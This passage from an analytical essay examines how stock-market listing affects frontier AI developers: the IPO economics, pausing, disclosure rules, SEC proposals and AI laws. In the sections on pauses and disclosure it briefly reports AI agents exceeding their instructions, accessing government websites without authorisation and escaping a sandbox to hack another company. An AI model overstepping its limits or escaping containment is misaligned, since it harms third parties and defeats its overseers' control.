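If the insiders wait a year instead, everyone will know whether the takeoff has happened. The company can then raise $80 billion by selling 2.67% of itself if it is worth $3 trillion, or 8% if it is worth $1 trillion. Either way, the buyers get shares worth what they pay. The insiders should therefore list now only if they expect the delay to cost more than $26.7 billion.

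The answer changes with what the insiders believe, while the market's estimate stays at 25%:

| Insiders' estimate of the chance of takeoff | Value they expect next year | What they think the shares sold are worth | Effect of selling now on existing owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.2 trillion | $64 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| 25% | $1.5 trillion | $80 billion | None |
| 50% | $2 trillion | $106.7 billion | Loss of $26.7 billion |
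| 75% | $2.5 trillion | $133.3 billion | Loss of $53.3 billion |

Expecting a takeoff is a reason to wait only if insiders think it more likely than investors do. If investors also put the chance of a takeoff at 50%, they would value the company at $2 trillion. It could then raise the same $80 billion by selling a 4% stake, and its owners would lose nothing by selling early.

Anthropic's accounts show how much selling early can cost in hindsight. The company had borrowed from investors using convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz attributes its loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to this effect, and EconoTimes reports a further $21.9 billion in the third quarter, mostly from the notes. Anthropic paid out no cash for these losses, but they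 represent about $100 billion of gains that went largely to the noteholders instead of the existing shareholders. The notes may still have been a good decision, because the money may have paid for the computers that made the company more valuable.

### When delay lowers the chance of success

The example so far assumes that a takeoff is equally likely whether or not the company raises money this year. Suppose instead that the company can't buy its next set of computers without the $80 billion, and that waiting would lower the insiders' estimate of the chance of a takeoff from 50% to 45%. A takeoff is worth an extra $2 trillion, so each percentage point of probability is worth $20 billion. Waiting would save the owners $26.7 billion on the share sale but cost them $100 billion in expected value.

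A drop from 50% to 48.7% would cancel the whole saving. If a company can't get the computers any other way, almost any effect on its progress outweighs the cost of selling shares too cheaply. But a company with a year's spending already in the bank can delay the IPO without delaying the computers.

This sum counts only money for shareholders. Waiting would also preserve the freedom to pause, which was Altman's reason for staying private, and might reduce the chance of a disaster. A model of share prices can't be used to measure what that reduction would be worth to people who own no shares.

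### When private investors see more

A company can also raise money privately. Suppose it shows its research to a few large funds under a confidentiality agreement, and they conclude that the chance of takeoff is 40%. They would value the company at $1.8 trillion and take a 4.44% stake for $80 billion. The insiders think that stake is worth $88.9 billion, so the owners lose $8.9 billion instead of $26.7 billion.

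Private investors usually want a discount for holding shares they can't easily sell. In this example, the private round remains cheaper than the IPO as long as the discount is less than a sixth. At a 10% discount, the owners would lose $18.8 billion. A very large round might need a bigger discount, because the company would have to bring in less enthusiastic investors to fill it.

An IPO also narrows the information gap, since the prospectus gives everyone the same facts. Before Anthropic published its S-1, PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 but thought the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. The S-1 resolved most of that uncertainty. A company can disclose its accounts and voting rights in a prospectus much more easily than an unpublished research result, though, so private investors probably still know more about takeoff. Anthropic warned in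 its amended S-1 that it might soon meet its own threshold for accelerated progress, but a fund could learn much more from a day with the research team.

### Does Anthropic's decision fit?

Anthropic's finances and its leaders' expectations both seemed to favour waiting. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what its contracts required it to pay over the next year. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its leaders also expect rapid progress. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, compared AI's recent acceleration to a driver going from 60 miles an hour to 200. He attributed the acceleration largely to models helping to build their successors (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for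 the AI startup*). Myers and Majluf would expect insiders who expect such rapid progress and have plenty of cash to hold on to their shares.

One possible explanation is that investors had become nearly as optimistic as the insiders. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion in November, and buyers paid more than the top of the original price range. But not all of that optimism was about takeoff. The investor Kevin O'Leary, quoted in *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO raises the stakes for its enterprise AI business* (Estrada, 2026), recommended the shares because AI could make companies in every part of the economy more productive. Buyers who agree with him could value Anthropic very highly and still think a takeoff unlikely.

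The insiders' sales are weak evidence of what they believed about the share price. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares in the IPO, about 2%. Estrada reports that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, were among the sellers but sold only small parts of their holdings. People who thought the price was far too high would have wanted to sell more. But founders who sell heavily at an IPO frighten off buyers, so they might have sold little regardless of what they thought.

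A better explanation is that a delay would have hurt the company even with so much cash. As Zinner notes, Anthropic orders computing long before it expects to use it, so its cash balance in 2026 affects what it can sign up for in 2029. The existing cash comfortably covered the coming year, but not the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. In the example, listing was worthwhile if a delay would lower the chance of takeoff by just 1.3 percentage points. Anthropic's actual sale was larger, at about $118 billion before fees, so the same gap in beliefs would have cost its owners about $39 billion, but a drop of about two points would still justify that. Executives who thought more computing would make a real difference to their research could easily have expected a bigger drop.

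The model leaves out Anthropic's other reasons for listing, such as the plans to give shares away. It also leaves out ordinary mispricing. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, which suggests that the company could have raised about $6.5 billion more in the IPO at that price, or nearly $16 billion more at the first day's close. Companies often accept a loss like this to make sure an IPO sells out, regardless of anyone's views on takeoff.

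The decision fits the model, but it is also consistent with a wide range of beliefs about takeoff, so we can't infer from Anthropic's listing that its insiders privately doubt a takeoff, or from OpenAI's delay that Altman expects one. OpenAI's $122 billion round would cover less than two years of spending at the $63 billion it projects for 2027, so for now it can delay the IPO without delaying its purchases of computing power. That will change as the money runs down. Altman told staff that submitting the draft S-1 early "gives us optionality if we want to go sooner", according to PYMNTS, and that option will be most valuable if OpenAI needs a lot of computing power at short notice.

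## Does a stock-market listing make it harder to do long-term research or slow down?

Studies of other industries suggest that companies do less original in-house research after they list, but that listing can also raise money for projects a private company couldn't afford. None of these studies covers a company that wanted to halt its most valuable project for safety reasons. The evidence on that comes from a few decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 and calculations of who would lose money from a halt.

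### Patents after an IPO

Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, so their next inventions might look worse even if listing did no harm. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. But a company might also withdraw because its research is going badly, so the paper uses changes in the Nasdaq index shortly after each filing. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw, but has little to do with the quality of its research.

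Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies that file for an IPO complete it if the market then rises, and 70% do if it falls. Five years later, patents from all the companies that filed before a rise receive 0.8 fewer citations on average than patents from those that filed before a fall. If the market affected research only by changing which companies listed, the extra 20% that listed after a rise must account for the whole gap, so listing reduced their citations by an average of four per patent. If their patents would have received ten citations each had they stayed private, that is a 40% fall.

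Bernstein estimated that innovation fell by about 40% over the five years after a company listed, while companies that stayed private carried on much as before (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013). An early draft, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011), had put the fall at 50%. Part of the decline came from skilled inventors leaving. Those who stayed also did less original work, and Third Way's *Innovators Dilemma IPO or No* puts the fall in their high-quality innovation at 48%. But the listed companies hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

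A weakness of the method is that a falling market could affect research in other ways, such as by making it harder for a company that withdrew to raise private money. But that would probably make the private companies' research worse, so the true harm from listing could be larger than the estimate.

### Investment by listed and private companies

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested substantially more, and they raised investment more when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which suggests that managers of listed companies cut investment to protect short-term results.

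Two other studies found advantages for listed companies when projects need a lot of outside money. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu compared patents from listed and private companies in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017). In industries that rely on outside finance, the listed companies produced more patents, and their patents were better and more novel. They had no significant advantage in industries where companies mostly pay for research out of their own earnings.

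Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard studied 74,670 natural gas projects in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016). Private companies adjusted their drilling when the projects were cheap, but when new opportunities needed a lot of capital, they sold the projects to listed companies instead of drilling more.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Frontier AI looks more like the capital-intensive gas projects than a typical research business. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, so Acharya and Xu's result suggests access to the stock market should help its research overall. But money for computing may not help safety work with no obvious product, which is closer to the exploratory research that seems to suffer after an IPO.

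Anthropic's share price is probably also very sensitive to its results, and Asker and colleagues found the most pressure at companies whose share prices are. In October, after news that Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz.

Founder control might offset some of this. Bernstein found that the decline in innovation was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, probably because such executives worried less about losing their jobs. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela chairs the board. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the founders can't use their votes to keep researchers from leaving once those researchers can sell their shares.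 Most of Anthropic's staff probably can't yet sell freely.

Anthropic is also far larger than the companies in any of these samples, and AI developers keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. The 40% figure is therefore a poor forecast for Anthropic. The studies are a reason to watch whether its senior safety researchers leave in 2027, but they don't show that its research will get worse.

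### What a pause would cost

Some of the ways a developer can slow down hardly affect its current revenue. If it stops training its next model, customers can keep using the existing one. The pause might even increase revenue at first, because computers reserved for training can serve customers instead. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

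If a rival releases something better, Anthropic's revenue could fall much faster than its long-term computing bills. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) ("Anthropic files its 338-page S-1 prospectus") reports that 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges. Many of the customers who pay these charges can move work to a competitor without waiting for a subscription to end.

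If a six-month pause led customers to move a tenth of their usage elsewhere, Anthropic could easily afford the lost revenue. Based on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, it would lose $1.7 billion a quarter, or about 1.5% of the $117 billion it expected to keep from its November share sales.

The effect on the share price could be much bigger, because the price depends on profits that investors expect many years from now. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, a pause that delays all of those profits by six months makes the company worth about 4.7% less, or $70 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. If rivals keep going and permanently take a quarter of the profits, the loss is $375 billion. Most of the loss from pausing while rivals continue therefore comes from rivals overtaking the company, and that part would disappear if everyone paused together.

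A fall in the share price also makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares. If the price drops by 30%, the company must issue 43% more shares to give a new employee the same value. Some staff might leave for a rival that hasn't paused, but others might leave if the company refuses to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, calling for companies to coordinate on slowing the race in order "to survive".

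The higher cost of the next fundraising round matters only if the company needs the money soon. Anthropic has the cash from its IPO, so it may be freer to pause than OpenAI, which is still private but will probably need more money sooner.

If a pause makes the company less valuable, private shareholders lose as much as public ones, and OpenAI's investors presumably expect rapid growth too. But if the company is listed, its share price shows the loss straight away and in public.

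### Pauses by a private company

OpenAI has slowed down more than once while private. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported one slowdown. In September, a month after that slowdown, the company paused training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

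A week later, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions show that a private company under heavy commercial pressure can slow down, but not that a listed one couldn't. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny by then, and another incident could have harmed it far more than a short delay would.

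Private ownership doesn't guarantee caution either. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, nine months before it listed, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic may already have been expecting to go public by then, but competition with other developers is enough to explain the decision.

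### Anthropic's "Pacing the Frontier" position

Anthropic has mostly said that it would slow down if others did. In a June 2026 post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if it could verify that other developers had done the same. It added that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

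Dario Amodei made the position more definite in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He didn't propose that they stop training models. His plan had three parts:

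- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the example above, coordination would reduce the loss from $375 billion to $70 billion. That is a good reason to prefer a joint slowdown, and it applies to private companies too.

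Anthropic took a similar position in its S-1 in October. It named the responsible development of advanced AI as the public benefit that it must weigh against profit. It also warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). On Mowshowitz's reading, though, Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. Apart from the evaluators, it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

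On that last point, shareholders' interests conflict directly with a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing for an IPO while it called for restraint.

### What Anthropic did after listing

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would slow down somewhat on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to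 safety and security work. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The shares rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). They had fallen below the $83 IPO price the week before. Investors didn't panic, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay, and they may have been reacting to something else.

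The delay was also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that a six-week halt to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thought the model he used slightly underestimated the delay. Keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day pledge hopelessly inadequate.

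Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times treats the gap between that and 14 days as a sign of pressure on AI companies, including from investors. That may be right, but competition would produce the same gap whoever owned Anthropic's shares, because a voluntary wait holds back only Anthropic, while a legal requirement would also hold back its US rivals.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term losses to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. In October, Anthropic told investors that it would slow down only with the industry, but in November it took some steps alone. If listing made Anthropic less willing to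 slow down, the effect was not strong enough to prevent those steps.

### The antitrust suit

A joint slowdown would hurt each developer less than slowing down alone, but it carries a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that pauses by itself makes no agreement, so according to Lawfare, purely voluntary pauses raise little antitrust concern, even when public pressure leads several companies to pause. The risk rises if companies commit to pausing together.

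Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that rivals quickly gave Amodei's September essay their public support. Altman had already told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its competitors, though he thought they might not agree. On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

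The subscribers will need more than similar statements to win. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour. The companies can answer that each had its own reasons to be careful, and OpenAI had begun slowing down in August, before Amodei published his essay. Private discussions about how long to pause, or which models to hold back, would be much more dangerous for the companies.

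A listing makes it slightly harder to discuss a slowdown without appearing to invite rivals to collude, because executives of listed companies regularly discuss their plans on investor calls that rivals can hear. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using such a call to invite its main competitor to end a price war. An AI executive who told investors "we'll wait if the others wait" could face a similar accusation. It would be safer to announce a delay and give the company's own safety reasons for it.

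### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that a listing had changed a safety decision would be a record of the decision-makers giving the listing as their reason. For example, board minutes might show that safety staff asked for a three-month delay and that directors cut it to one month because of the share price. Concern about losing customers or about a rival's new model would not be enough, because a private company would have those worries too.

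Without such records, outsiders could compare how a company handled similar problems before and after its IPO. They could check whether it began to shorten safety tests or release models just before its quarterly results, or before staff became free to sell their shares. A single rushed release would prove little, but a repeated pattern that a private competitor didn't share would be fairly strong evidence. OpenAI is the only major US developer available for comparison, and an imperfect one because it also expects to list.

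Anthropic's next decision on pretraining could be an early test. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The research group METR, which began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices this autumn, may be able to judge whether that progress is real. If Anthropic goes ahead while METR thinks important work is unfinished, commercial pressure will be an obvious possible explanation, but evidence from inside the company will be needed to tell whether the pressure came from shareholders or from competitors.

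## What must a listed company disclose that a private one can keep secret?

A company that lists its shares in the United States must publish its accounts, its most important contracts, its top executives' pay and its main risks. No securities rule requires it to say how much of its research is done by AI, or to announce that its staff think a model is dangerous. Outsiders can sometimes infer a little about both from the figures it publishes. As a private company, OpenAI can keep almost all of this information secret, but several new AI laws apply to it as they do to Anthropic.

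### The registration statement

The S-1 normally contains three years of audited results, management's explanation of how they changed, and a description of the business, its risks and how it plans to use the money raised. Companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion count as "emerging growth companies" and may show only two years of results. Anthropic's revenue was far above that limit, and it left the "emerging growth company" box unticked on the cover of its S-1.

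*Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins, 2026) reports Deutsche Bank's view that private model makers "make only limited disclosures" and that listings will show how their businesses work. For self-improvement, the most useful figure is probably research and development spending. US accounting rules require a company to disclose the total, and management has to explain large changes. If AI were taking over the research, spending on computing should grow much faster than spending on researchers, but training bigger models in the ordinary way would produce the same pattern. Companies also don't have to report safety research separately.

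A listed company must also file its material contracts. These include unusual contracts and ordinary ones that the business depends on heavily, so a large computing contract may qualify. The filing could show when new capacity arrives and who can cancel the contract. If a developer bought far more computing than its customers seemed likely to use, it might be planning to use the rest for automated research.

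Management must also discuss known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on the company's finances. The SEC sets that threshold above a remote chance but below better than even. Executives who privately thought a takeoff next year was 60% likely would find it hard to leave that possibility out of this discussion, while a 5% chance would more naturally go among the risk factors, the S-1's list of things that could hurt investors.

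### Annual and quarterly reports

The annual report, Form 10-K, updates most of what was in the S-1. Anthropic's first is due by the end of March 2027. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is shorter, and an outside accountant reviews its figures without fully auditing them. It must include any material changes to the company's risk factors. Readers should learn more by comparing successive reports than by reading any one of them. For example, a company might say for a year that AI "may" come to do most of its research, and then say that it does.

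Auditors check a company's accounts, not the safety of its models. Eventually they must also give an opinion, called an attestation, on its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Large new companies need an attestation by their second annual report, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. For Anthropic that would be in early 2028. If its AI agents could change the billing software without a person's approval, the auditor might report a material weakness in those controls. An attestation could therefore reveal something about how far a company trusts its agents, though only in its finance systems.

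According to Fortune, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, said in April that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue. The public can't check that, though OpenAI's investors may be able to.

### Reports on particular events

A listed company must report some events on Form 8-K within four business days instead of waiting for its next quarterly report. These include major contracts outside the ordinary course of business, large new debts, a change of auditor, a change of control, and the departure of a director or certain top executives.

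Since 2023, a listed company has also had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone the report if it would endanger national security or public safety. Theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would very likely qualify. The developer might also have to report a model breaking out of its sandbox and hacking another company, as OpenAI's did, if the incident put the developer's own systems or data at risk and the consequences were material to investors.

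The form has no specific entry for an AI safety incident, a halted training run, or a model that can suddenly do research by itself. A company may report these voluntarily, and might want to if it expects the news to leak.

The rule on departures has a similar gap. It covers the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and anyone else whose pay the company has to disclose by name. A head of safety who resigned in protest would usually be covered only if he or she was among the best-paid executives.

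### Proxy statements and executive pay

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement on the matters they will vote on. The statement gives the pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), and explains how the board set it. A company that paid its chief scientist a bonus for automating research by a certain date would probably have to describe the bonus, but it could leave out the exact target if publishing it would help competitors. Most large companies must also hold an advisory vote on executive pay at least every three years.

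The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders put their own proposals in the proxy statement. Investors in Alphabet and Meta have used the rule to seek reports on the risks of generative AI. The board usually publishes its reasons for opposing a proposal, even if it fails. The rule requires an investor to have held at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, so someone who bought in Anthropic's IPO can't use it until November 2027.

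Delaware law also requires Anthropic and OpenAI, as public benefit corporations, to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. A private company can show that report to its shareholders alone, but a listed company can hardly keep it secret, because anyone can buy its shares.

### Share sales by insiders

A listed company's directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of its shares must publicly report most trades in those shares within two business days. They must report gifts of shares too, so the public should be able to see some of the donations that Anthropic's founders have promised. Nobody has to publish who sold shares in a private company's tender offer.

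Insider sales are weaker evidence about research than they might seem. Insiders can't legally trade on material nonpublic information, so executives usually sell under plans they set up in advance. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale, so a sale in June reflects a decision made by March. During a takeoff, that decision could be badly out of date. Cancelled plans may reveal more, and companies must report them each quarter. If several executives cancelled their plans to sell in the same quarter, investors might suspect that the research was going well. But most researchers aren't senior officers and can sell without reporting anything.

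### Telling some investors first

Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars listed companies from giving material information to analysts or shareholders before everyone else. If a senior executive reveals such information by accident, the company must usually publish it within 24 hours.

Like a private developer, a listed one can show its research to one large fund under a confidentiality agreement. But the fund can't trade the developer's shares until the information is public or out of date, so fewer funds will want to see it. The regulation doesn't stop a company from sharing its results with a government, or with outside safety testers who promise to keep them confidential.

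Going public could also make executives more guarded. Altman has discussed training delays and takeoff fairly freely on podcasts and in messages to staff. Lawyers at a listed company would probably want to check such remarks first, so the public might hear fewer candid comments even though it would probably get more documents.

### What counts as material

Many of these duties cover only material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Materiality is hard to judge for an event that may never happen. The US Supreme Court addressed this in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). The company, Basic, had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, then agreed to one at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold at lower prices after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks don't become material until the companies agree on the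 price and structure of the deal.

The Court rejected that argument. It ruled that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its likely size relative to the whole company. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be large enough.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion learns that one of its models has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would halve the company's value. The accident would wipe out $750 billion, so the expected loss is $37.5 billion. That is 2.5% of the company's value, or about $2 on an $83 share. The Court set no numerical threshold, but most investors would surely want to know about a risk of that size.

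The calculation also depends on what investors already believe. If they have assumed a 5% chance, the company's estimate adds little. If they have assumed 1%, the share price reflects an expected loss of only $7.5 billion, and the news should reduce the company's value by another $30 billion.

Nobody can measure the probability of a takeoff or an AI accident very well, though. Executives who put the chance of the accident at 0.5% would calculate an expected loss of $3.75 billion, or 0.25% of the company, and might honestly conclude that the risk was immaterial. The company makes this judgment first, and a court reviews it only if someone sues.

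### What a listed company can still keep secret

A company does not have to publish information just because it is material. The Court wrote in *Basic* that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading", and a company may answer questions about a merger or a new model with "no comment". If it says more than that, it can be liable for false statements and misleading half-truths. European Union law is stricter, since it requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, with some exceptions.

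Nasdaq has a broader rule that requires its listed companies to disclose material information promptly, except in unusual circumstances. Investors generally can't sue to enforce it. The exchange can suspend trading in a company's shares or delist them, but it seems unlikely to delist one of its largest companies over a late announcement.

Companies may black out terms in the contracts they file only if those terms are immaterial and the company treats them as confidential. They don't have to ask the SEC first, though its staff can demand the full text. A company might, for example, black out the price per chip but leave the total commitment visible.

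Risk factors are often boilerplate. A company has reason to list every danger it can think of, because the warnings help its legal defense if something goes wrong. The SEC discourages generic risk factors, but a sentence such as "our models may behave in unexpected ways" could describe a remote worry or something that happened last week. Outsiders will usually learn more from a change in a warning's wording than from the warning itself.

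The most basic limit of these disclosure rules is that they protect investors. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does. If a $1.5 trillion company had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill a million people and bankrupt it, the expected number of deaths would be 100. The expected loss to shareholders would be $150 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which might well be immaterial.

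### The SEC's plans for lighter reporting

The SEC proposed several changes in 2026 that would reduce what listed companies have to publish. Morrison Foerster noted on 18 November that many of the agency's recent proposals weren't yet final, and the existing pay rules remain in force.

The best-known proposal, from May, would let companies replace their three quarterly reports a year with one semiannual report, the new Form 10-S. The report would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ended, and an auditor would review but not audit it, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). A company that chose this might publish no new accounts between its annual report in March and the middle of August. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, argued in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that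 rigid rules had stopped companies and investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suited them.

As of 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the SEC's plan to cut company filings, according to a tracker cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

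A less well-known SEC proposal, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), could matter more for AI developers. A company would have to meet the full reporting requirements only after five years of public reporting, and only if its publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row. The current threshold is $700 million. About 19% of listed companies would face the full requirements, down from 35%.

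The SEC's proposal has no upper size limit, so it would cover new companies worth more than $1 trillion. CFA Institute's *Investors Should Be Watching More Than Just the SEC’s Proposal* (2026) points out that Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI could use the exemptions. For their first five years they could skip the auditor's attestation and the advisory vote on pay. They could also leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports.

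If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, Anthropic's first attestation would move from early 2028 to early 2032. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher and Jack Clark's forecast date for an autonomous loop both fall within that period. A listed company would most naturally warn investors about such changes in its risk factors. Anthropic might keep publishing them anyway, because specific warnings strengthen the legal protection for forecasts made outside an IPO.

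Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objects that this plan would make limited disclosure the default. Congress intended the lighter rules as a temporary concession to new companies below a certain size. Georgiev also doubts that the SEC has the legal authority to make such a large change. CFA Institute accepts lower costs as a legitimate goal but finds the exemptions hard to justify for very large companies.

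The plan would also let large companies include fewer years of accounts in their S-1 filings than they must today, according to the law firm Cleary. If OpenAI waits until the rule takes effect, it could go public while disclosing less than Anthropic did. Lighter disclosure would slightly weaken the case for staying private.

On 13 November, the SEC (2026) proposed that companies should in most cases have to disclose pay for only two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief. The public would then usually no longer learn a chief scientist's bonus, and the company might no longer have to report the scientist's departure on Form 8-K. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could first use the rule in their 2028 proxy statements if the SEC adopts it in 2027.

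The other proposal, from 16 September, would abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law. No state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Large investors would also no longer have to file a public notice when they urge other shareholders to vote a certain way. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in the IPO might therefore never get to use Rule 14a-8.

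### AI laws that ignore who owns the shares

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose much of what securities law does not. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and explain any major change to it within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

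The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which is where self-improvement would mostly happen. The safety framework must cover the risk that such a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are not public. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must give a reason for each redaction.

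SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, regardless of the effect on investors, but it defines those incidents fairly narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's sandbox escape might not have met either test.

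New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53 does, at 72 hours. The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties, which include assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, presumptively apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply and requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

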